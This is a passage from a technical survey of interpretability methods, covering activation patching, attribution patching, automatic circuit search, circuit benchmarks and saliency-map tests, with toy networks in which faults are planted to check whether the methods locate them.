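The damaged network contains enough information to tell the two faults apart. With the encoding fault, "a" and "x" have identical embeddings, and with the processing fault they don't. An experimenter who suspects that the network treats "a" as "x" can compare the two embeddings without needing a twin. In a trained network, two embeddings would rarely match exactly, so the experimenter would have to decide how similar they must be to indicate an encoding fault.

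### Published patching between two models

Researchers have patched activations between a model and its fine-tuned version, which resembles patching between twins. However, fine-tuning changes weights throughout a network, so the first site with an effect may not be the only origin. The researchers were also tracing learned abilities or habits, so they had no planted fault to check their answers against.

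*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) uses a task that lists the contents of seven boxes and then asks what one of them contains. Llama-7B got 66% right, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%. The researchers ran the same questions through Llama-7B and a fine-tuned version, and copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the fine-tuned version into Llama-7B. Copying a late group of heads, which fetch the name of the object, recovered the entire gain. Copying an earlier group, which passes on the object's position, recovered a large part of it.

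The late heads would recover the gain whether fine-tuning improved them or they only received better information, as the attention block does in the counting example. The recovery therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the late heads. Prakash and colleagues suspect that other components contribute to the improved values.

Sun and colleagues found that weight patching picked out earlier components than activation patching did. They also traced the late signal backwards, from the 20 attention heads that activation patching ranked highest to the neurons that supply them. These neurons overlapped with those from weight patching by about 35% on average. Tracing back from a carrier therefore seems to lead part of the way to the source, at least if weight patching locates the source correctly.

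In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) patched in both directions between three language models and versions of them fine-tuned for 12 tasks. They copied the cache of keys and values that attention heads use to read earlier tokens. This separates changes in how a model processes the prompt from changes in how it generates the answer.

A habit such as always answering in German mostly transferred with the cache. The base model adopted it when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model lost it when given the base model's. Skills such as extracting records in JSON format generally did not transfer to the base model. Copying the cache in both directions also revealed two cases that an experiment in only one direction would have missed. On Llama, written step-by-step reasoning appeared if either the cache or the weights came from the fine-tuned model. On Qwen, when the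 copied cache left out the last token of the prompt, some harmful behaviour appeared only if both came from the fine-tuned model.

Copying can also fail because the experimenter picks the wrong part of a value. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in certain Fourier planes, which describe periodic structure, raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a low-dimensional difference between the two models' values raised it to 73.0%.

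### Components that matter only together

The first-site rule can fail even with a healthy twin if the network has more than one fault. If the experimenter plants both faults from the counting example in one network, the output on "x a x b" is still 1, 1, 1, 3/4. Copying in the healthy embeddings no longer restores the correct output, because the MLP now receives a real "a" and wrongly marks it. The first restoring site is the MLP, so the experimenter misses the faulty embedding table.

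In the breaking direction, the first breaking site is instead the embedding table, because copying the damaged embeddings into the healthy twin produces the wrong output. Together, the two experiments show that there are two faults, because the damaged embeddings are enough to cause the error but replacing them with healthy ones does not remove it.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general pattern using AND and OR gates. If a result needs both A and B, breaking either one destroys the result, but restoring only one does nothing. If either A or B is enough, restoring one works, but breaking only one does nothing. Patching single components in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter.

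This seems to happen in language models. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, studied Qwen2.5-0.5B on short arithmetic word problems. They ran the model once with a prompt that elicited written reasoning and once with a prompt that elicited a direct answer, then copied attention-head outputs from the first run into the second. Copying the output of any single head produced no meaningful shift towards the first run's behaviour, but copying the outputs of a selected set of heads together did. The result shows that these heads have a joint effect. Because nobody knows the true circuit for this task, it can't show whether the set is missing heads or includes some that don't belong.

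### Compensation by later layers

A component can also look unimportant because others make up for its loss. The Hydra effect, in which one attention layer compensates for another, was found in experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts, which amounts to a breaking patch. *The Hydra Effect* reports that, in the middle layers, later changes made up for about 70% of the lost support for the model's preferred token. Some of this compensation came from attention layers that increased their contribution, and some came from late MLPs that normally suppress the preferred token but now suppressed it less.

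*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures the compensation for a single head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

A head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct token's score without going through later components. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varies greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeds the head's direct effect, so that removing the head improves the prediction.

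These studies removed healthy components, but compensation could also distort a search for a fault. In the breaking direction, it makes the fault's origin look weaker than it is. In the restoring direction, it can make a carrier look stronger than the origin. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points in a healthy network, and head H contributes 2 of them. A fault earlier in the network reduces H's contribution to 0. A backup head that responds to the faulty component, but not to H, then adds 1.4 points, which brings the lead to 2.4.

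Restoring the faulty component brings the lead back to exactly 3, for a restored share of 1. Restoring only H returns its 2 points while the backup keeps adding 1.4, so the lead rises to 4.4 and the restored share is 3.3. A ranking by effect size would therefore put H ahead of the faulty component. A restored share well above 1 suggests that some other component is still responding to the fault.

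Backup components are difficult to find because they may do almost nothing in the intact network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds them by removing the main components first and then measuring how much more each remaining component matters. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, this method recovered the backup heads that earlier researchers had documented. It also found missing parts of circuits in eight other models. These tests used healthy circuits, but the same procedure could identify which components are masking a planted fault. Ahmad and colleagues found that many backup components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, which suggests that some can be detected without removing anything.

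### Patching a single direction

Components often hold several kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in a component's output. If $v$ is a vector of length one, the experimenter replaces the damaged run's value $h$ with

$$h + (v \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

where $h_{\text{donor}}$ is the value from the donor run. This leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

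*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. Its smallest example has three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The network therefore returns $x$ through the third unit. The first unit is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but always 0.

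With $x = 1$ as the base and 5 as the donor, patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the result expected from copying the input, but the patch does not change the third unit. Instead, it uses the difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one.

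Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and Name Mover heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The researchers used optimisation to find a direction that carries the signal, first in the layer-8 MLP and then in the residual stream. A successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name.

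| What they patched | Share of the right name's lead removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Entire layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the entire MLP slightly helped the right name, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that name's lead. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same treatment. They conclude that the first direction is largely an illusion and the second is a real part of the mechanism. They also suggest that dormant pathways explain Hase and colleagues'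 observation that editing a fact can work in layers that don't store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks distribute information, and point out that a useful direction need not avoid the part that later weights ignore. To show this, they apply the test to the third unit in the small example, which everyone agrees carries the input. After they remove the unit's disconnected part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

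That figure depends on not rescaling the remaining vector, which is shorter than one, although the patching formula assumes a length of one. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction leaves the same rescaled vector, so the test can't distinguish it from the correct direction in this network. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails here, though not because it rejects the correct direction.

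They also object that the GPT-2 patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the lead, because several components share the signal and patching one of them may not be enough to flip the answer.

If copying a component's entire output from the healthy run into the faulty run does not restore the right answer, but copying only one direction of that output does, the successful patch has created a combination of values that occurred in neither run. It may be possible to repair the error at that component, but the experiment gives no reason to conclude that the error originated there.

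### When the error moves to other positions

The September 2026 study of corrupted inputs shows that a corrupted position can quickly stop looking important. The researchers trained a 10-layer attention-only network to continue arithmetic sequences. They then corrupted some of the numbers in each sequence, so they knew which positions were damaged. They copied values from the run on the intact sequence into the run on the corrupted one and, for each position, measured the average absolute change in the correct answer's score.

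*Spontaneous Context Restoration* reports that the corrupted positions had about 20 times the effect of the clean ones at layer 0. By layers 3 to 4 this had reversed, and the effect at corrupted positions was close to zero. In the late layers, almost all of the effect was at the final position, where the network makes its prediction. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern, although the depth of the reversal depended on the task.

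By the middle layers, attention has already copied information from the corrupted positions to others, so restoring the original positions there is too late to remove the error. An experimenter who began patching at layer 4 would conclude that the error came from tokens that were never corrupted. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the counting example. Before the second attention block, the error is only at the position of the "a". After the block, it is at that position and every later one.

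Because this study copied activations between inputs, it can show where corrupted information entered but not whether a later component processed it badly. Its measure also counts helpful and harmful changes alike, so a large effect doesn't necessarily mean a patch restored the right answer.

### Does an effect survive a change upstream?

Researchers often measure components one at a time and then combine the results into an account of a circuit. This assumes that a component's effect stays the same when an earlier component changes. A fault is such a change, so the assumption matters when researchers measure a head in a healthy network and use the result to explain an error in a damaged one.

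In November 2026, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, proposed a direct test. Take two heads, A and B, where A's output feeds B. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the measured output when the experimenter forces A's output to $u$ and B's to $v$, with 0 standing for a head's unpatched value. The four-point transport contrast is

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

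$T$ is zero if patching B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. If the right answer (scored 1) needs both heads restored, as in an AND gate, the four outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and $T = 1$. If restoring either head is enough, as in an OR gate, the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and $T = -1$.

Ordinary patching usually can't supply all four values. When the experimenter patches only A, B recomputes its output from the new input, so the experimenter sees neither $Y(u,0)$ nor $Y(u,v)$. Kadu and colleagues calculated how much of the output function this can leave undetermined in an idealised case, where each component affects the next linearly and the output is a cubic polynomial in the components' values. With two components, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and single-site patching can determine at most 7 independent combinations of them. With five components, it can determine at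 most 16 out of 56, so the undetectable share rises from 30.0% to 71.4%.

The result in GPT-2 small was much more favourable than this calculation might suggest. Across 31 combinations of a prompt and a pair of heads (one S-Inhibition, one Name Mover), changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. The largest deviation within each combination had a median of 17.4%.

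In a repeat on 24 new prompts, with the criteria registered in advance, the results met both limits on size in all eight sentence templates. A planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise, so Kadu and colleagues still call the overall result exploratory.

This supports reusing single-head measurements in at least one well-studied circuit. But the experimenters fixed the Name Mover's output, so they tested only whether the two heads' contributions add up at the end. They did not test whether changing an S-Inhibition head alters what the Name Mover writes, which is the S-Inhibition head's main role in the published circuit. They also used a healthy model and took replacement values from ordinary prompts, whereas a planted fault could push the heads well outside that range.

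### Controls

Before scoring activation patching on planted faults, a tester should run these checks:

1. **Copy a run's values into the same run.** The output should not change. If it does, the code is probably copying to the wrong position or component. Kadu and colleagues also repeated their runs in reverse order with a different batch size, to measure how much the output varies through rounding alone.
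2. **Give each suspect healthy inputs.** Restore everything before a component, leave the component itself alone, and check its output. A wrong output identifies an origin. In the network with both faults, this test finds the embedding table and the first MLP and clears the second attention block.
3. **Patch in both directions.** A site that restores the output but does not break it, or the reverse, points to a second fault, a backup or a joint effect.
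4. **Use donors that should not work.** Dura and colleagues tried random values, which failed to reproduce the effect, and values from other questions, which produced a weaker version of it. The second result suggests that part of their effect was not specific to the problem. For a single direction or a small set of directions, the equivalent is a random set of the same size, as in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*.
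5. **Patch the entire component as well as any direction inside it.** If only the direction works, the patch may have activated a dormant pathway.
6. **Patch suspected partners together.** The four-point contrast shows whether their effects add up, and needs only two more runs for each pair of replacement values.
7. **Read the patched output.** When Loos and Eberle put the base model's cache into models fine-tuned to parse sentences, 17 to 41% of the answers collapsed into repetition. A score alone could make this look like the clean removal of a skill.
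8. **Move the fault.** Plant it at another stage, match its effect on the output, and repeat the search with the same kind of donor. If the reported site stays where it was, as it does with "x b x b", the search is not locating the fault.

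## Testing gradient-based scores and automatic circuit search

Gradient-based scores estimate the effects of activation patching without requiring a separate run for every site, and automatic searches look for a whole circuit. Researchers have tested these methods on networks with known circuits, but those networks worked correctly, so the published results measure how well the methods find circuits, not how well they find faults. The counting example is small enough that we can work out by hand what some of the methods would return for a fault.

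### A straight-line estimate

Suppose a component has the value $a$ in the current run and $a + \delta$ in the donor run, and $M$ is the output measure. The true effect of the patch is $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. Attribution patching follows the tangent at $a$ instead of the real curve:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so the remaining work is a multiplication per component.

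The estimate fails if the slope changes along the way. For example, if a network's output is $\max(0, a-1)$, moving $a$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at $a = 0$ is 0, so the estimate is 0. When $a$ moves from 2 to 0, the gradient at the starting point is 1 and the estimate is −2, twice the true effect of −1.

Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the path from one value to the other:

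$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a M(a + t\delta)\,dt$$

At the points 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the gradients are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. The formula is exact if only this component moves and the average uses enough points.

### Encoding faults that a gradient can miss

In the encoding fault from the counting example, the network reads every "a" as an "x". The opposite fault, where the network reads every "x" as an "a", is just as easy to plant by copying the row for "a" over the row for "x". The network then returns 0, 0, 0, 0 on "x a x b" instead of 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

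Suppose the first MLP has one unit per token. Each unit computes $\max(0, \cdot)$ of its token's dimension in the embedding, and a lookup table then turns the units' outputs into marks. The table below shows what happens to the output at the second position when the experimenter copies values from the healthy twin into the damaged network.

| Component patched | "a" read as "x": true effect | "a" read as "x": estimate | "x" read as "a": true effect | "x" read as "a": estimate |
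|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| First MLP | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second attention block | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With the original fault, attribution patching is exact everywhere, and the first site with an effect is the embedding table. With the opposite fault, the unit for "x" is at exactly 0, where common software sets the gradient of $\max(0, \cdot)$ to 0. The embedding table therefore gets a score of 0, and the first site with a nonzero score is the MLP. An experimenter would report a processing fault, although the MLP works correctly.

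Taking the gradients in the healthy run instead has the opposite problem. It finds the embedding table when "x" is read as "a" but misses it when "a" is read as "x". Integrated gradients finds the table in both cases because the gradient is 1 everywhere on the path except at its end.

Averaging along the path is less reliable when a softmax is involved. In the fault where the head at the second position wrongly includes the third, the score is 1 instead of 0. Correcting it would lower the output from 2/3 to 1/2, a change of −0.17. The gradient in the damaged network predicts −11.1, about 67 times too much, and the gradient in the healthy twin predicts almost no change. Nearly all of the change happens when the score is close to 1, so an average over five evenly spaced midpoints gives an effect of only 0.0002. With 32 midpoints, the effect is 0.14, which is close to the actual 0.17.

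### From components to connections

Edge attribution patching applies the same estimate to connections. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, a change in one component's output reaches the input of every later component, and the score for a connection from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_v}$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ in the two runs and $z_v$ is the input of $v$. The procedure is short:

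1. Run the network on the original input and on a contrasting one, and save every component's output.
2. Run one backward pass from the original output to get the gradient at every component's input.
3. For each connection, multiply the sender's difference by the receiver's gradient.
4. Rank the connections, usually by the size of the score.

The integrated-gradients version keeps the first factor and averages the second over several runs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One blends the embeddings of the two inputs in several proportions, and the network computes everything else from the blend. The other blends the internal values directly, one layer at a time, so the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers. Blending the embeddings takes less compute, but it changes all the components at once, so the guarantee of exactness for a single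 component doesn't apply.

### Searching for a circuit

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) relies on real patches instead of gradients. It removes connections one by one and keeps the ones that matter. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, it starts at the output and moves back towards the input tokens:

1. List all the components and connections, and choose a threshold.
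2. At the component nearest the output, replace the value on one incoming connection with its value from a contrasting input, or with zero.
3. Measure how much the output changes, most commonly with the KL divergence.
4. If the change is below the threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the other incoming connections, then for each earlier component that still feeds into the circuit.

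The order in which ACDC tests connections can affect which ones it keeps. If either of two connections is enough to produce the answer, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other.

Subnetwork probing learns which components of a network to keep. Each component gets a mask between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 keeps the component's normal value, 0 replaces it with the component's value on a corrupted input, and anything in between mixes the two. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the network's output close to the original while switching off as many components as possible. A coefficient sets the balance between these goals. The edgewise version has a mask for each connection instead of each component.

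Suppose an experimenter runs ACDC on the two damaged networks from the counting example, with "x a x b" as the input and "x b x b" as the contrast. At a low threshold, ACDC keeps the same three connections in both: embedding table to first MLP, first MLP to second attention block, and second attention block to output. ACDC has correctly found the path that carries the difference between "a" and "b", but this path doesn't distinguish the encoding fault from the processing fault.

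As with activation patching, the result is more useful if the replacement values come from the healthy twin. With the processing fault, the embeddings are identical in both networks, so ACDC deletes the first connection and the remaining path starts at the faulty MLP. With the encoding fault, ACDC keeps all three connections.

### Perfect scores on compiled networks

The first tests of ACDC on known circuits used small Tracr networks. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that ACDC recovered these circuits completely when it replaced activations with zeros. This method suits Tracr networks unusually well because most of their activations are already zero. Replacing an idle component's activations therefore changes nothing, and ACDC can delete its connections immediately.

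O'Neill and Bui (2024) tried to find circuits without patching in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe its input values using a few active features at a time. They trained it on the outputs of attention heads for ten examples, some that required the circuit and some altered so that they had no right answer. They reduced each head's output to its strongest feature and counted how many of these features appeared only when the circuit was needed. They included the heads with high counts in the proposed circuit.

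When GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right name, this method found the heads in the published circuit with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for subnetwork probing and 0.78 for ACDC. It took seconds, while ACDC can take hours.

The AUC was 1.0 on four Tracr networks, whose tasks were reversing a list, sorting a list, sorting by frequency, and the `frac_prevs` program from the counting example. But a Tracr network performs only one task, so no input switches its circuit off, and O'Neill and Bui had to make the negative examples by altering the heads' internal vectors. They added random noise to a head's vector if the corresponding weights were all zero, and otherwise set the vector to zero.

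The answer key therefore determined how O'Neill and Bui altered each head. A method only had to distinguish vectors that had gone silent from vectors that had become noisy, and the silent group was essentially the circuit. O'Neill and Bui call the task relatively simple. The perfect score shows that their software works as intended, but it is very weak evidence that the method can find an unknown circuit. A test with planted faults could have the same flaw if the experimenter damages different sites in different ways.

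### Five methods on 16 trained networks

InterpBench, which uses trained networks, is a harder test. Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on its 16 main networks and calculated the AUC over connections for each.

ACDC did significantly better than node subnetwork probing, with a p-value of about 0.0004 and an effect size $A_{12}$ of about 0.742. Earlier tests, mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly, but with integrated gradients over ten points it was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

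Edgewise subnetwork probing came a close third. It was significantly worse than ACDC but not significantly different from the integrated-gradients version. Gupta and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients is "as good as ACDC" on these tasks, but finding no significant difference on 16 networks doesn't establish that. Their test treated the methods' scores as independent samples, although every method ran on the same networks. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive.

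Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the networks. They suggest that the gradients were small because training continued until the networks matched their programs perfectly, and that this explains why subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching did worse. The example of $\max(0, a-1)$ shows how this could happen. The function is flat at the starting point but steeper further along the path, where integrated gradients also measures the slope.

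This explanation seems right for edge attribution patching but less convincing for subnetwork probing, because the edgewise version also learns from gradients and did fairly well. Another possible reason is that node subnetwork probing selects components rather than connections. If it keeps two components, the usual scoring counts the connection between them as kept, even if the circuit doesn't use it. This would lower its AUC over connections however good its gradients were.

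On one network, case 33, every method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC. Gupta and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares a wider range of methods, mostly on language models whose true circuits are unknown. To include one network with a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues followed the InterpBench procedure and trained a six-layer transformer to complete sentences with the right name.

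The table gives their results for this network and for GPT-2 small on the same task. The first column is the AUC over connections, where higher is better. The second measures how far the proposed circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, where lower is better.

| Method | AUC on the known circuit | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
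| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients, blending internal values | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of single neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Single neurons with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learned masks) | 0.74 | 0.03 |

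The strangest result is the AUC of 0.28 for exact patching, the method that the gradient-based scores approximate. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several. Fewer examples would make the ranking noisier, but noise should pull the AUC towards 0.5, not below it. At 0.28, true connections usually rank below false ones, and reversing the ranking would give 0.72. Something systematic must be responsible, perhaps the way the ranking treats positive and negative effects.

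Small differences in the first column shouldn't count for much, because they come from a single network. Random scores should average 0.5 but got 0.44 here, which shows roughly how much chance alone can move a result. The gap between 0.71 and 0.73 is too small to be evidence that integrated gradients made things worse. Still, the pattern differs from the one on the 16 InterpBench networks, where plain edge attribution patching did poorly, so performance appears to depend on the network as well as the method.

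Exact patching also ranked differently in the two columns, coming closest to GPT-2's behaviour but doing worst on the known circuit. Gupta and colleagues had described InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models either. The result for exact patching is a reason to doubt that claim, although GPT-2 is not one of the most advanced models. Alternatively, the behaviour score may be too generous, since a circuit can score well on faithfulness without being the right one.

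Later entries don't resolve the disagreement. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), Arad, Belinkov and colleagues describe a competition based on MIB in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods, another measured whole paths from input to output instead of single connections, and the third worked on how to choose connections from a ranking. The leading entries matched or slightly improved on the behaviour scores of the best earlier methods, but the published results don't include scores for any of them on the network with the known circuit.

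The third team noticed that some connections get positive scores on some examples and negative scores on others, so they recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the data and discarded connections whose sign was unstable. Arad and colleagues think this may make the circuit behave more like the whole model. But this filter could make faults harder to find, because it could remove a faulty connection that helps on most inputs and does harm on a few.

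### Where the estimate goes wrong

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error of attribution patching itself. If the output measure is smooth, a Taylor expansion splits the error into two parts:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) - \nabla_a M \cdot \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the component's value changes. The first part is usually larger and grows with the square of the patch's size.

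Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component itself, for example of a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network, which processes the component's output. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local value gave errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

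They therefore compute $\delta^\top H \delta$ for the whole network, which takes one additional backward pass per component and doesn't require the full matrix. The same quantity gives a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a M \cdot \delta|}$$

A score near 0 means that the first-order estimate is probably fine, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. This caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than 50%, but only about a third of the flagged components were that far off. On GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged by a cut-off of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

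For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the path into several steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each. The table shows the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, completing names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
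| Llama-3.1-8B, completing names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, completing names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for a second-order formula, which made the estimate overshoot. Using five steps fixed this. On factual recall, no method was accurate. Integrated gradients should be exact with enough points, but with ten points it was also off by 40.6% on Gemma, possibly because the output changes sharply between the points, as in the softmax example.

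The error can change a circuit. For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 detects repeated names, and activation patching ranks it 7th in importance. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The reliability score flags the head with a value of 1.32, and the correction moves it up to 12th.

If gradient-based scores tended to underestimate early components, they would shift attribution from the component where an error starts towards the components that pass it on. This happened in the counting example when the network read "x" as "a". However, one head is not enough to establish this tendency, and on Pythia-410M the least reliable estimates were in the middle layers, 11 to 15.

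Neither the correction nor the reliability score handles $\max(0, a-1)$ well. At $a = 0$, the function's slope and curvature are both 0, so the corrected estimate is still 0. The reliability score becomes 0 divided by 0, which Zhang and Wang treat as infinite, so the component at least gets flagged.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, uses a few real patches to correct the other estimates. The team found that a handful of components cause most of the error (four accounted for 80% in one GPT-2 example) and that the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They therefore patch a small sample of components, take the median error, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch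 the components with the largest estimates.

A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned on some prompts reduced the error in average effects on other factual prompts by 75 to 79%, with no further patching. But corrections learned on the healthy twin may be wrong for the damaged network, because the errors depend on how later layers respond, and a planted fault can change that response.

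Both studies use activation patching as the standard for comparison, and neither plants a known correct answer to check against. Even a perfect correction would therefore only reproduce the results of activation patching, including the wrong ones it gives when the patched-in activations come from another input.

### Gradients at the end of training

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports the most negative result for attribution patching. McCann trained a two-layer transformer to check sequences of brackets, then replaced each component with its average value and measured the effect on the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Attribution patching is meant to predict these effects, but in five training runs its predictions had correlations of −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585 with the measured effects.

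Three of the five correlations are negative, which McCann describes as anti-correlation. But each run has only ten components, so a correlation must reach about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. Only one of them does, and only just. The results are better evidence that the predictions were useless than that they were systematically backwards. On Pythia-70m, a small language model, the correlation across its six layers was 0.05.

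Integrated gradients correlated with the measured effects at more than 0.9995 on the bracket networks and at 0.98 on Pythia-70m. McCann moved one component at a time from its average value to its normal one, and for that path the formula equals the measured effect by definition. The high correlations therefore confirm that 32 points along the path were enough for an accurate average, but they are not evidence that the method finds the right mechanism.

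McCann attributes the failure of attribution patching to convergence. Near the end of training the loss is close to a minimum, so its gradient is small and mostly noise, while replacing a component is a large change. The small gradients in InterpBench may have a similar cause. KL divergence from the network's own unpatched output is an extreme case, because it reaches its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so every gradient in the unpatched run is exactly zero. O'Neill and Bui note that edge attribution patching can't use it for this reason.

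The choice of measure may therefore partly explain why these results differ from those of Zhang and Wang, whose uncorrected estimates were often reasonable. They measured the log-probability of the right answer after altering the prompt, which gives the model inputs it handles less well.

Planting a fault after training has a similar effect. On the inputs that the fault affects, the damaged network is no longer near a minimum of its loss, and its output differs from the healthy twin's. Gradients may then be larger and more informative than in the healthy network, so attribution patching could work better on faults than it does on healthy circuits. Further training with the fault in place would probably shrink the gradients again.

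## Testing saliency maps on bugs in data, weights and inputs

A saliency map scores the pixels or tokens of an input, while the scores in the previous section rank components inside the network. A map might still show that a model is faulty, or even at what stage it went wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by planting four bugs across an image classifier's training data, weights and test inputs.

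Data, weights and inputs are different from the encoding and processing stages inside a network. A bug in the training data can affect every layer, and an unfamiliar test input leaves all the weights unchanged. Only the weight bug has a known location in the network, so the study mostly tests whether saliency maps reveal that a fault exists, not where it is.

### Four planted bugs

The researchers compared about 15 methods of three kinds. Gradient methods include the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Integrated Gradients. LIME and SHAP fit a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. Modified back-propagation methods, such as Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass a score back through the network using different rules from those for ordinary gradients.

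The researchers compared pairs of maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For some bugs they also measured the rank correlation between the maps' pixel scores.

| Stage | Planted bug | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Birds always against sky, dogs always against bamboo | Map and a mask of the background | SSIM 0.78 to 0.98 with a lenient mask |
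| Training data | 10% of labels flipped | Maps of an image from networks trained with its right and wrong label | SSIM 0.73 to 0.99, so no method clearly showed the bug |
| Weights | Layers re-initialised, starting from the output | Maps before and after | Most methods changed; six modified back-propagation methods ignored the later layers |
| Test input | Pictures of clothes given to networks trained on other images | Maps from these networks and from one trained on clothes | SSIM 0.12 to 0.93, but rank correlations mostly near 0 |

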